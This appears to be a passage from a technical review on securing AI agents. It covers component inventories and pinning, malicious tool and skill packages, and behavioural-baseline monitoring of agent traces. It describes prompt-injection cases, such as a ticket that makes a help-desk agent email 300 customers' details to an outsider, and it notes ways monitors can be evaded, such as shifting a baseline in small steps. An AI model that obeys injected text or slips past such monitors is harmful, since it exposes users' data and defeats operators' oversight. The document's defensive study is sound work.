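The bill of materials comes from the first set of links, and the other two support security checks. The graph also includes the approval step that guards the email tool. If a developer removed that step, a list of components would not change, but the graph would show a direct route from the agent to the email tool.

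Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three BOM generators on 100 open-source projects. AgentFlow analysed 98 and reported 2,295 components and 1,008 links. Trusera's tool listed more entries (3,615), mostly models and software packages, but no agents and no links. Drako's tool reported agents and tools but did not link them, and Cisco's linked agents only to models. Wang and colleagues give no error rate for these counts, so a higher count could mean better coverage or more mistakes.

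In a larger set of 5,399 projects, AgentFlow flagged 238 in which a prompt could influence a sensitive operation, such as sending data out or running code. Two of the researchers inspected 100 reports and found that 73 were right. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the operation at its end was fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query. They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. So the links themselves seem fairly reliable where AgentFlow recognises the code.

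AgentFlow handles only Python programs written with five frameworks, and it misses connections that developers build in their own way. It also doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code. For those, the harness's configuration and the tool lists from its servers are a more practical starting point for tracking components.

### Locking skills to known contents

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify produces a BOM for skills in CycloneDX format. Each entry lists the skill's version and hash, its declared permissions, the other skills it needs and any known vulnerabilities. SkillFortify also writes a lockfile that records the exact version and hash of every skill in an approved installation. When someone installs the agent again, the installer recomputes each hash and compares it with the lockfile. A mismatch means the skill or the lockfile has changed since approval.

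Before it writes the lockfile, SkillFortify looks for a set of versions that work together and need no more access than the operator allows. If a skill's new release needs network access and the policy forbids it, SkillFortify picks an older release or reports that no acceptable combination exists. Choosing among 1,000 skills took about 27 milliseconds. In ten trial configurations, two runs on the same input produced identical files, so any later difference points to a real change.

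SkillFortify also scans skills for malicious content. It extracts the commands, web addresses and code in a skill and compares the access they need with what the skill declares. Bhardwaj tested it on 540 skills he had constructed, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. He notes that real skills would be a harder test, since harmless ones often run programs and use the network, whereas his harmless examples contained nothing suspicious. The scanner found only four of the eight skills whose names imitated a known one, and none of the eight that exploited a clash with the name of an internal package. To recognise either trick, a scanner needs a list of legitimate names as well as the skill's contents.

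Each entry also has a trust score between 0 and 1, which SkillFortify multiplies by the lowest score among the skills that entry depends on. A skill that scores 0.9 but relies on one that scores 0.4 ends up at 0.36. Without updates, the score halves about every 69 days. This decay makes sense for abandoned software with unfixed faults, but it restarts with every new release, including one that makes a trusted component malicious.

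### Components that turned hostile

The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through the Postmark mail service. Its author, who had no connection with Postmark, published more than a dozen harmless versions. In September 2025, a new version added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address outside the user's control. This exposed anyone whose agent used the new version, as well as the people they wrote to. Koi Security, a company that monitors software packages, found the change when its software flagged the new version's behaviour.

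Comparing declared operations, as in the earlier example, would have missed this, because the tool could already send email and its name and arguments stayed the same. Only the version and the hash changed, as they do in every release. A BOM would have been more useful after the discovery, when companies needed to know which agents had run that version.

Attackers can also publish a component that is malicious from the start. In January and February 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc placed hundreds of malicious skills in the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. According to Bhardwaj, the skills installed a program that steals credentials from developers' computers. The marketplace required no review, signature or declaration of capabilities, and skills ran with all of the agent's privileges. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then available,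 and 335 of the 341 came from this campaign.

That is about 12% of one marketplace at a particularly bad time. Bhardwaj also cites a scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms, which confirmed 157 as malicious, or less than 0.2%. The two counts cover different collections and may define "malicious" differently, so neither gives the chance that a given skill is dangerous. Where a skill comes from probably matters more to an operator than the average rate.

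### A list of parts is not a record of a run

One objection to component tracking is that an inventory lists what an agent could have used rather than what it used. An assistant may have 30 skills installed but load only two. Xia and colleagues therefore separate the inventory from *provenance*, the record of which skills were used in a particular run. Even this record is limited, because a log can show that Claude read the instructions in a skill for PDF files but not whether it followed them.

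Some flaws appear only when the agent runs. Hao and Tan's program could find four of their six types of flaw in the BOM. The other two involve the movement of data: one tool's output passes to another that sends it out, or text in an image determines what a later tool does. In one case, an address in an image became the destination of an outgoing call. The BOM described each tool accurately, and the problem appeared only in the trace.

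The natural reply is a run-time BOM. For each run, the harness would list the model version, tool descriptions, skills and memory entries that the agent actually loaded, with a hash for each, and attach the list to the trace. Hao and Tan's format already has optional fields for such evidence. Existing systems are less advanced. Xia and colleagues examined the documentation of eight systems and rated how fully each carried out the tasks in the researchers' own design. Of the 15 ratings of "partial" or "not established", 14 concerned evidence and feedback. Most of these systems are better at controlling which skills enter a run than at showing afterwards what the skills did.

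### Hosted models and signed statements

A customer cannot hash the weights of a hosted model because the provider does not share them. The inventory therefore has no hash for the model, the component that chooses each of the agent's actions.

The provider could supply an attestation, a signed statement about what it is running. Safronov and colleagues designed a bill of materials in which every training dataset, program, configuration and set of weights has a signed hash, and each product links to the materials that went into it. A provider could use the same method to state which weights a model name currently refers to and which settings they are served with. Customers would record each statement and compare it with the next, without seeing the weights.

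They would still have to take the provider's word, since they cannot recompute the hash. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" in their system does not mean secure. A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but a provider could sign a false statement, and a correctly signed model could still behave badly.

Until providers offer such statements, an operator can request a dated model version where one is available and store the version name returned with each answer. The operator can also run the same test tasks every day, which may reveal changes the provider has not announced. Providers retire old versions, but a retirement date gives the operator time to test the replacement.

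### Pinned versions and tests on change

The most serious objection is that a component can be listed with a correct hash and still be malicious. An operator could have accurately recorded the bad version of postmark-mcp, and the package would still have copied the company's mail.

Advocates reply that the list makes it possible to control changes. An operator can *pin* a component by naming its exact version and hash and refusing anything else until someone approves it. An agent pinned to an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have kept sending mail normally. Pinning does not help people who first install a component after it became malicious, or who pick a malicious skill from a marketplace. It also works only for files the operator stores. A server that someone else hosts can change while keeping the same address, and the operator can at most notice a change in its tool list.

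Before approving a new version, the operator can test it:

1. Install the new version in a separate copy of the agent, with dummy data and no working credentials.
2. Compare the two bills of materials and read every description that has changed.
3. Run the same tasks several times with the old and the new version.
4. Compare the results, the tool calls and the network traffic, including traffic that the tool does not report.
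5. Update the pin if the differences have an innocent explanation.

The fourth step could have exposed the copied emails, since an extra recipient would appear in every message that left the test system. Rare faults are harder to catch. If an update makes the assistant misbehave in 10% of runs, 20 test runs have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing the problem. Malicious code triggered only by a certain date or a real customer's name would pass no matter how often the operator repeated the tests.

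Pinning also delays useful updates. If a pinned package has a known security flaw, the agent keeps the flaw until someone approves the corrected version. GitHub updated its tool server roughly every ten days in the summer of 2026, so a developer reviewing each release would have had to do a review that often for one server. A team with dozens of components can't review every release that closely. It could apply routine updates after automatic tests and reserve human review for those that add an operation, change a tool's description or reach a new outside system. An update like the one to postmark-mcp would then get no human review unless the automatic tests checked where the mail went.

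## The case for comparing behaviour with a learned baseline

An agent with locked versions and narrow permissions can still do harm using the operations it is allowed. For example, a help-desk agent needs to read customers' tickets, search the company's help pages, look up accounts, send emails, issue refunds and close tickets. If an injected instruction in a ticket makes it look up 300 other customers and email their details to an outside address, every call uses a permission the job requires, and no component has changed. The run stands out only because the agent normally looks up one account, that of the customer who wrote the ticket.

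Advocates of behavioural monitoring base their argument on cases like this. A rule limiting the agent to one account per ticket would have stopped the attack, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Software that builds a behavioural baseline from past traces would pick up the same pattern without anyone having to specify it.

The operator has to record the right details, though. In Ben Naim's example, the analytics agent exported customer data through its usual role, but it had not opened the customer table in four months. That made the query unusual on its own, although Ben Naim argues that no single event was unusual and that the harm lay in their combination. A baseline would have flagged the query if it recorded table names, but not if it recorded only "read from the warehouse".

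A high deviation score means that an action is unusual, not that it is harmful. The help-desk agent's first refund in a foreign currency might score high even if it is harmless, and a misleading reply to a customer might score low.

### From user profiles to program profiles

In 1987, Dorothy Denning described a model of intrusion detection that did not depend on any particular computer system. In her model, software keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares every new log record with it, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. Companies now sell later versions of this approach as user and entity behaviour analytics, which also profiles devices and service accounts.

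*Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, explains why profiles of people's behaviour are hard to use against employees who abuse their access. People's habits change, so analysts who know the organisation must keep adjusting the profiles. Analysts also need to know a person's role, current work and data to tell an attack from a legitimate but unusual task. Existing systems raise far more false alarms than analysts can review.

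Some programs are easier to profile. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, studied programs that run with full administrative rights, because these do a limited range of things and their behaviour is fairly stable. They recorded the order of a program's system calls, its requests to the operating system. Suppose a normal run makes these eight calls:

```
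open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

The software stores in a database which calls appear up to three places after each call. For instance, it stores that `read` and `getrlimit` can come directly after `open`. If a new run has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its 18 pairs of calls are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

For sendmail, a program that delivers mail, 112 varied test messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the database of normal behaviour. When Forrest and colleagues compared normal runs of other programs with this database, between 5% and 32% of the system-call sequences were unfamiliar. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program.

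Forrest and colleagues wanted to test how well a simple definition of normal behaviour would work, so they ignored the arguments of each system call. Ignoring arguments would matter more for the help-desk agent, because it uses the same tool to email the customer or a stranger. Sendmail's code also limits the order of its calls, whereas a language model can request any tool at any point.

### Building a baseline

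The operator first chooses whose behaviour the baseline should describe. As with permission logs, the operator usually combines the records of all copies in a deployment. If the agent does several kinds of work, a separate baseline for each makes departures easier to see. For example, looking up a customer's payment history is normal for a refund but odd for a password reset. But each separate baseline is learned from fewer runs. A new model or prompt may also require a new baseline, because the old traces describe an agent that behaved differently.

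The next choice is which events to include. For most purposes, the record needs at least every tool call, with its arguments, result and position in the run. *TrajAD* (2026) also includes the model's written reasoning before each action, but an operator who buys an agent from another company may not have access to this reasoning.

Raw events contain too much detail to compare directly. If the baseline stored every email address, each new customer would look like an anomaly. The operator therefore reduces events to features, for example by replacing an address with "the customer on this ticket", "a colleague" or "anyone else". The help-desk agent's features might look like this:

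| Feature | Normal behaviour | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Searches the help pages in most runs | Issues a refund for a password problem |
| Arguments | Looks up the account named in the ticket | Looks up someone else's account |
| Data touched | Contact details and orders | Saved payment details |
| Destinations | Emails the customer on the ticket | Emails an unknown address |
| Order | Looks up the account before a refund | Issues the refund first |
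| Volume | One or two lookups per run | 300 lookups in one run |

The next step is a learning period. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour by exercising as many of a program's normal functions as they could and by tracing its live use. For an agent, test tasks can cover rare duties before release, and the operator controls what they contain. Live traces show what users ask for, but they may include an attack and, like permission logs, can miss rare work. A gap in a baseline usually does less harm than a gap in a permission list, because the first legitimate use of a missing action triggers an alert instead of a failed task.

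After fitting a model to the traces, the operator needs to set a score above which the software alerts someone or stops the agent. One method is to score normal runs that were not used to fit the model and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed. With 2,000 runs a day, that would mean about 20 false alarms daily. Whether catching real attacks would justify the work of handling those false alarms depends on how common attacks are.

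The operator also needs a rule for updating the baseline. If every new run is added, an attacker can shift the baseline in small steps until harmful behaviour counts as normal. If the baseline never changes, false alarms accumulate as the agent's work drifts. A reasonable compromise is to add only runs that scored low or that a person has cleared, and to keep dated copies so that the operator can undo a bad update. Low-scoring runs can still shift the baseline slowly, so the operator should also compare it with a copy from several months earlier.

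### Scoring a single step

Suppose the help-desk agent has just read a ticket and can call any of five tools next. In 1,000 past runs, it searched the help pages 700 times, looked up the customer 290 times and sent an email 10 times. It never issued a refund or closed the ticket at this point, though it did both later in some runs.

A simple deviation score is the *surprise* of the next step, measured in bits:

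surprise = −log₂(*p*)

where *p* is the estimated probability of the tool the agent chose. A step with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and each further halving adds another. If *p* were simply the share of past runs, a tool the agent had never used at this point would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding one to each tool's count. With five tools, the total becomes 1,005.

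| Next tool | Past runs | Smoothed probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | 700 | 701 / 1,005 = 69.8% | 0.5 bits |
| Look up customer | 290 | 291 / 1,005 = 29.0% | 1.8 bits |
| Send email | 10 | 11 / 1,005 = 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| Issue refund | 0 | 1 / 1,005 = 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| Close ticket | 0 | 1 / 1,005 = 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

A threshold of 8 bits would flag an immediate refund but no emails. Lowering it to 6 bits would also flag emails, and would have produced ten alerts in the 1,000 past runs.

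Including the recipient in the score better separates suspicious emails from ordinary ones. Suppose all ten emails went to the customer on the ticket, and the operator sorts recipients into that customer and everyone else. With add-one smoothing, the probability that an email goes to someone else is 1/12, which adds 3.6 bits. An email to someone else then scores 10.1 bits, about as much as a call to a tool the agent has never used at this point, while an email to the customer scores 6.6. The 8-bit threshold flags only the email to someone else.

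The scores depend on how many runs the operator has observed. After 100 runs, a never-seen tool scores log₂(105), or 6.7 bits, so the 8-bit threshold would not flag any choice of tool. That is sensible, because 100 runs are weak evidence that the agent never does something, but the operator may mistake the lack of flags for a sign of safety.

The operator must also decide how to combine the scores of a whole run. A sum penalises long runs, since 20 ordinary searches score as much as one use of a never-seen tool. An average can hide an unusual step, since one 10-bit step among 19 ordinary searches gives an average of only about 1 bit. Taking the highest single score avoids both problems but misses harm that builds up through ordinary steps, such as 300 lookups. A separate count would catch the lookups.

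### Choosing a model

The simplest model is a set of actions, or pairs of actions, seen before. Forrest and colleagues used one, and so does AgentGuardian, which allows one tool to follow another only if it did so during staging. Alerts from this kind of model are easy to understand. But the model treats an action seen once the same as one seen a thousand times, so it accepts a single mistake or attack from the learning period as normal.

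Transition probabilities, as in the help-desk calculation, record how often one action follows another, but they are usually based only on the previous action. If the agent reads confidential data, searches the help pages twice and then sends an email, the probability of the email depends only on the search just before it.

A graph can connect steps that are far apart, for example by linking an email to the earlier lookup that supplied its text. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes GUARDIAN, a graph-based detector for groups of agents. It compresses a graph of the whole system, tries to rebuild it and looks for anomalies in how well the rebuilt graph matches the original. A learned sequence model, which is a neural network that reads the steps in order, can apply the same principle to a single run and pick up patterns longer than one transition. However, it needs many traces,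 and its score does not show why a run looks unusual.

A language model can also act as a judge. It reads the task and the trace, then decides whether the actions make sense together. Because it doesn't rely on past runs, it works on an agent's first day but has no record of what that agent normally does. It is also slower, and hostile text in the trace may influence it.

Researchers have so far put more work into judges than into learned profiles. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and classes nine as anomaly detection. Six of these rely on language-model monitors or similar analysis of the task's context. Two learn criteria from measurable features of earlier runs, and one looks for fixed signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating the same calls without progress.

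Training can improve a model's ability to judge agent traces. *OpenClawBench* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with a much smaller model trained for the study on 9,809 labelled traces. On one group of 423 traces, 86 of them anomalous, the trained model had an F1 score of 0.633 and GPT-5.4 had 0.552. The labels covered faults such as ignoring an error, so the result applies more to careless work than to attacks. Even the trained model missed many faults or raised many false alarms.

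### TraceAegis

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, combine a learned record of past runs with a language model that checks their content. They tested the system on two agents. One directs patients to the right clinic, and the other submits a company's purchase requests. For the clinic agent, TraceAegis works as follows:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs the inputs, outputs and order of all calls. The system does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
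2. The software sorts the tools into levels, based on where they appear in normal runs. The tool that lists valid symptoms comes first, the tool that recommends clinics second, and the tools of the individual clinics share the third level. If the agent contacts orthopaedics before psychiatry in one run and after it in another, the software treats their order as unimportant.
3. It splits each run into short units. A run that ends with both clinics becomes two units, one that leads to orthopaedics and one that leads to psychiatry.
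4. A language model turns each unit into a rule and merges similar ones. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts either.
5. When a new run arrives, the software checks whether each of its units has occurred before. If one has not, it flags the run. Otherwise the language model checks whether the details fit the rules, so a patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to an ear, nose and throat clinic would also trigger a flag.

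A patient with several symptoms can visit clinics in many orders, so most combinations would count as new against a baseline of complete runs. The levels solve this problem.

For each agent, Liu and colleagues produced 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal traces, the agent followed an unfamiliar and malicious sequence of actions. For example, one agent used its file tools to search for sensitive files. It had those tools to save checklists for patients, so the search was harmful but within its permissions. In the other half, the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong, as when the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

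They tested five language models, each with TraceAegis and on its own. They do not state a false-alarm rate, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures fit a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, which would leave 1,000 normal traces for building the rules. From this one can calculate how many normal traces each method flagged. The two models with the highest average F1 scores gave these results:

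| Agent and model | Abnormal traces caught: model alone | With TraceAegis | Normal traces flagged: model alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

The profile greatly increased detection, but it also increased false alarms in three of the four cases. Results depended heavily on the model. With Gemma-3-27B, the smallest of the five, TraceAegis flagged about 36% of the clinic agent's normal traces.

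For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences, whichever model it used. It caught at most 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content. This makes sense because ordinary software can check whether a sequence has occurred before, while a language model has to judge its content. That judgement is deliberately lenient, since each group of conditions needs only one item that matches the rule, and extra items do not count against the run. This prevents alarms over wording but might let an attacker add one wrong detail to an otherwise normal request.

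Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the levels, GPT-OSS-120B detected only 58% of the clinic agent's abnormal traces and, by the same calculation, flagged about 74% of the normal ones. Without the content rules, its detection rate fell only from 97% to 92%. So most of the benefit came from breaking runs into units that recur.

Another test used a technology company's agent that searches for software vulnerabilities, normally in five stages. An internal team altered its runs in a sandbox. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3%). Liu and colleagues do not give the number or rate of false alarms for this test, so it shows only how many attacks the system can catch.

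All three agents follow fairly fixed workflows, which suits a method that looks for recurring units. A general coding assistant would be a harder test. TraceAegis also never discards a relation it has learned, so an attack in the learning data, or a procedure the company no longer uses, would still count as normal until someone rebuilt the profile.

### Tests on other agent traces

One profile can also cover many kinds of task. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a sequence model on 5,752 good traces from two public collections, which include banking and telecoms tasks. The model checks whether a sequence of steps fits the user's request and whether the model can rebuild the sequence from a compressed version. For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into good traces, such as a search for new apps while the agent was changing a customer's phone plan.

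Advani's model caught 91% of the altered traces and, judging by its precision, also flagged roughly 5% or 6% of the good ones. Its F1 score was 0.92. Three standard outlier detectors that averaged all the steps in a trace scored at most 0.69, because averaging hid a few bad steps among the good ones. The best language-model judge scored 0.95 but took about 600 milliseconds per trace, compared with 32 for Advani's model. The F1 score of Advani's model fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more.

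Advani also reports that the model caught 86% of 3,802 attacked traces in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. The test included no normal traces from that benchmark, so a detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar format would have caught 100%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model can distinguish attacks from ordinary work.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) used nearly all of the same attacked traces, together with 605 harmless ones. His detectors learn from labelled examples of both kinds, so they are not strictly baselines, but they show which features are informative. He measured performance as the probability that a random attacked session scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. His detector reached 0.64 with only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments.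 It reached 0.92 when it could use the meaning of the arguments and responses.

Most of these attacks changed a file path or a tool's output but not which tools the agent called, which is why the tool names were so uninformative. TraceAegis did well with sequences partly because half of its abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences. An operator therefore needs features that cover both the sequence of tool calls and the data passed to and from the tools, unless they can rule out one kind of attack.

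A neural network that used the links between calls scored only slightly higher (0.917) than one that didn't (0.896). A simpler method based on decision trees did best, scoring 0.975. It caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless sessions. Small changes were still hard to detect. One of the neural networks caught only 37% of the attacks that altered a tool's input but not its output.

Zavrak also found that a common test method exaggerates results. If sessions from the same task appear in both the training and the test data, a detector can learn which tools go with which task. With this overlap, the detector with limited features scored 0.90 instead of 0.64. Even his own better results may be somewhat high, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detector could have recognised that model's writing style. On a second benchmark,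 with shorter runs and more than 2,000 tools, his best method scored 0.78 and flagged 21% of harmless sessions.

### What an operator can do with a baseline

The most common use of a baseline is to alert a person. An alert is easier to judge if it describes the departure, such as "first email to an outside address in 1,000 runs", and links to the trace. Sets and transition tables show the departure directly, while a neural network needs extra software to show which step raised its score.

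A system can also use a baseline to delay unusual actions. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) describes a Linux extension that slowed a program down when its sequence of system calls became unusual. For the help-desk agent, the harness could carry out ordinary lookups at once but hold an unusual refund until someone approves it. People would see far fewer requests than if they had to approve every call, so they might read each one more carefully. A false alarm would then only delay the action, as long as someone is available to approve it.

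An action can be held only if a detector scores it before it happens. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can help only afterwards. Of the nine anomaly detectors in the survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, four could work while the agent was still running.

Before releasing a new version, the operator can run the same tasks on the old and the new agent and compare their transition tables. *EATS* (2026) includes this comparison for a medical agent that examines images. After its developers gave the agent evidence of how reliable each tool was for the case at hand, it followed a question about an image with the classification tool 16% of the time, down from 29%, and with another question 18% of the time, up from 5%. No other transition changed by as much as 5 percentage points. A reviewer would know which transitions to examine, and in this case the developers could explain the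 shift. The same comparison can reveal an unannounced change to a hosted model, for which a bill of materials has no hash.

After an incident, investigators can sort the steps of a long trace by anomaly score and read the most unusual ones first. They can then search other runs for the same departure from the baseline, which may show how many customers an attack affected.

A baseline can also supply a first draft of a policy. Ben Naim suggests generating network rules from the connections an agent actually makes, and system-call limits from the calls it uses. The help-desk agent's traces might lead to a rule that it may email only the customer on the ticket. Once the operator has approved that rule, the harness can enforce it on every call without relying on a probability. Such rules are safest where the operator can explain the pattern, since the agent may not have needed an exception yet.

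These uses need different levels of accuracy. An investigator who already knows that something went wrong can work with a rough baseline and ignore its mistakes. An operator who uses the same baseline to hold refunds will delay a customer with every false alarm. Ben Naim leaves unjustified use until after the other kinds of excess permission partly because the baseline must first be stable, which depends on how regular the agent's behaviour is.

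## Whether agents behave regularly enough for a baseline

A baseline is useful only if an agent's normal runs resemble one another more than they resemble harmful ones. A Cloud Security Alliance paper from April 2026 gives four reasons to doubt that they do. Many agents run under short-lived identities, which leave little history to learn from. An agent may do the same task differently each time. Agents often have broad legitimate access, so the first use of a new database is not clearly a warning sign. And some harm shows only in a sequence of actions, each of which looks normal on its own. The paper's survey figures are second-hand, so readers need the original surveys to judge them, and a survey of staff could not measure how regularly agents behave.

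Short-lived identities are the easiest problem to solve, because the operator can combine the records of all copies of an agent. The problem of sequences depends partly on what the baseline records. Researchers have directly measured how much runs vary.

### How much identical runs differ

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools for email, calendars and similar work. The study compares the order of tools in every pair of runs:

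similarity = 1 − (edits / number of calls in the longer run)

Here "edits" means the number of tool calls one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run into the other. Suppose one run lists calendar events, searches the contacts and sends an email, while another skips the search. One edit separates them and the longer run has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity over all tasks and models was 0.87, but the average overlap between the calls' arguments was only 0.69.

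Agents behaved more regularly when the task was clear. The averages were 0.89 for tools and 0.72 for arguments on clear tasks, but fell to 0.79 and 0.52 on vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so agents with real tools may vary more.

The differences in arguments were mostly harmless, since they had no clear relation to whether the agent succeeded. But they make it harder to use a baseline to detect attacks, because an attack may change the arguments, which vary most in ordinary work, without changing the agent's choice of tools, which is the most regular part of its behaviour. Most of the attacks in Zavrak's data followed this pattern.

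Yagubyan suggests comparing only the first two calls of each run with a reference run, because 60% of first differences appeared in those calls. This would be a poor check for prompt injection, because the agent has to read the hostile text before acting on it, and the harmful calls therefore often come later.

Narrow agents behave more consistently than general ones. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models in two settings. In the first, an agent answered factual questions with three tools, which let it search for pages, retrieve a page and give the answer. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model, and the standard deviation of the number of steps was 8% to 22% of the mean. In the second, the agent repaired software with unrestricted use of the command line, and the standard deviation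 was 18% to 69% of the mean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent model in both settings and Llama 3.1 70B the least, so consistency depends on the model as well as the type of work.

Even a small difference can change the course of a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 traces of coding agents, with ten runs of each task. The text of two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trace, even at temperature 0, which should make the model always pick the most likely next token. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Most differences in wording probably matter less, but a baseline that required one exact order of steps would raise many false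 alarms on agents like these.

Repeating a task is also an easier test than real use, in which an agent rarely receives the same request twice. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates consistency on one repeated task from consistency across different tasks. Consistency on a repeated task tends to rise with a model's accuracy, but consistency across tasks does not follow the same pattern. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that reliably passes repeated tests works in a similar way on new requests.

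### Averages over many runs

An agent's average behaviour is much more regular than its individual runs. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 coding traces. They gave each combination of model, harness and settings a profile of eight features, such as the share of actions spent reading files and how often the agent switched between types of action. They then tried to recognise each of 111 combinations from its work on a different set of code repositories. The closest profile was correct 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

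Some of that success may have come from differences between the tasks, because the combinations did not all work on the same ones. In a smaller test, 16 combinations did the same tasks in five programming languages. Profiles built from some of the languages identified the right combination in the others 90.3% of the time.

Badertdinov and Golubev also checked how often an unchanged agent appears to have changed. They split repeated runs of the same combination into two halves and compared the halves on six measures, including the number of actions and the number of tests run. For three of the measures, they report a false difference about 6% of the time, close to the 5% their method should produce by chance. At least one measure differed in 31% of comparisons, but three or more differed in only 0.8%. When they compared different models that solved the same number of tasks, three or more measures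 differed in 96.7% of pairs. An operator who watches several measures would therefore get fewer false alarms by waiting until at least three differ before concluding that an agent has changed.

This is good evidence that a baseline can detect a change in the agent as a whole, but not that it can find one bad run. Suppose the help-desk agent handles 50,000 tickets a day and looks up one account for each. If an attacker hijacks five runs and each looks up 300 accounts, the day's average rises only from 1 to 1.03 lookups per ticket.

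### Drift after an update

Averages can also shift sharply when someone changes the model, the harness or a setting. Badertdinov and Golubev compared several such changes on the same 110 tasks:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | Share of actions that read files | 32.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | Share of reads that use the command `sed -n` | 6.9% | 57.7% |
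| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions per run | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium to extra-high reasoning effort | Actions per run | 24.2 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, generic harness to Claude Code | Share of edits made with the harness's own editing tool | 37.0% | 92.4% |

After the update to Opus 5, a baseline of exact commands would have flagged a normal way of reading files as unusual, although the agent read files nearly as often as before. A baseline of action counts would have remained usable after that update, because the count barely changed (47.2 to 47.6), but not after the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the effort setting nearly doubled the number of actions, even with the same model.

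*RADE* (2026) measures drift as the probability that the old and new versions produce different outcomes for the same request, such as answering it or passing it to a person. If they differ on 14 of 200 requests, the estimate is 7%. This measure doesn't detect changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

The operator also needs to know how often one version gives different answers to the same input. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At the higher rate, a 7% difference between versions would be no evidence of drift. The operator could measure this rate by running the old version twice before testing the new one.

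Without that comparison, it is easy to mistake variation for drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper's suspected cause is a silent change by the provider, but a single failure could be ordinary variation. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports stronger evidence of drift, with eight runs in May and eight in June giving opposite results on the same dated version of GPT-4o.

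### Five harmful runs in 50,000

Even a regular agent can produce mostly false alerts if harmful runs are rare. Suppose 5 of the help-desk agent's 50,000 daily runs are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful runs and flags 1% of normal ones. It will raise about 5 true alerts and 500 false ones, so more than 99% of alerts will be false. The table shows the effect of other false-alarm rates:

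| Normal runs flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3,500 | 4.75 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 500 | 4.75 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.75 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.75 | 49% |

An alert would therefore be as likely to be true as false only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.01%. Catching all five harmful runs instead of 95% of them would hardly change the last column.

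Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one normal record in 100,000. He also cited research suggesting that most people who supervise power stations and factories have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Nobody had tested this on security staff when he wrote.

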